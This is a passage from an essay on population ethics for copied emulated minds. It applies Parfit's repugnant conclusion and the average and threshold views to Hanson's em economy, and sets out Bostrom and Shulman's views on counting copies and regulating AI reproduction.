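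welfare at running cost > welfare at a higher income ÷ income margin

Cheap virtual comfort makes this condition easier to meet, since a copy paid $1.00 already has most of what money can buy it. Hanson judges this future favourably partly because, he argues, so many creatures in it would find their lives worth living.

The total view implies that, however good the lives in a large population are, a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Copying workers makes the choice between such populations a practical one. Suppose a very pleasant life has 80 points an hour but costs $1,000 an hour to provide. The same money would run a thousand copies at $1.00 an hour each. If each copy had 0.1 points an hour, together they would have 100, which is better on the total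 view.

The average view avoids this, but it implies that adding people who suffer at −40 points improves a world where everyone else suffers at −50, because the average rises. Another view is that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive threshold. If the threshold is 2 points, a trillion copies at 3 points add 1 trillion, while 250 billion copies at 8 points add 1.5 trillion, so the smaller, richer population is better, whereas the total view ranked it worse. Nobody has found a principled way to choose the threshold.

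Any of these sums also requires deciding how to count copies. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. They also hold that a faster mind has the same experience in less time, so at a fixed hardware price a dollar buys the same amount of experience at any speed. Someone who thinks identical experiences count only once would value a million spurs doing exactly the same thing no more than one of them.

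Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people whom employers selected for being happy to work 18 hours a day. He would still fight for his own values, though he considers them arbitrary. Hanson thinks critics should look closely at how emulations live before rejecting them, as parents should before disowning a child.

Hanson also argued under *Superintelligence 18* that abundance for everyone would require strict limits on population, and so "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". Many philosophers would reply that nobody suffers from never being created, whereas a miserable copy suffers from existing. Bostrom and Shulman propose regulating AI reproduction to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of bad treatment or how their makers built them. Such a rule would allow a copy at a margin of 1 that enjoyed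 its work and forbid one at a margin of 4 that worked in fear.
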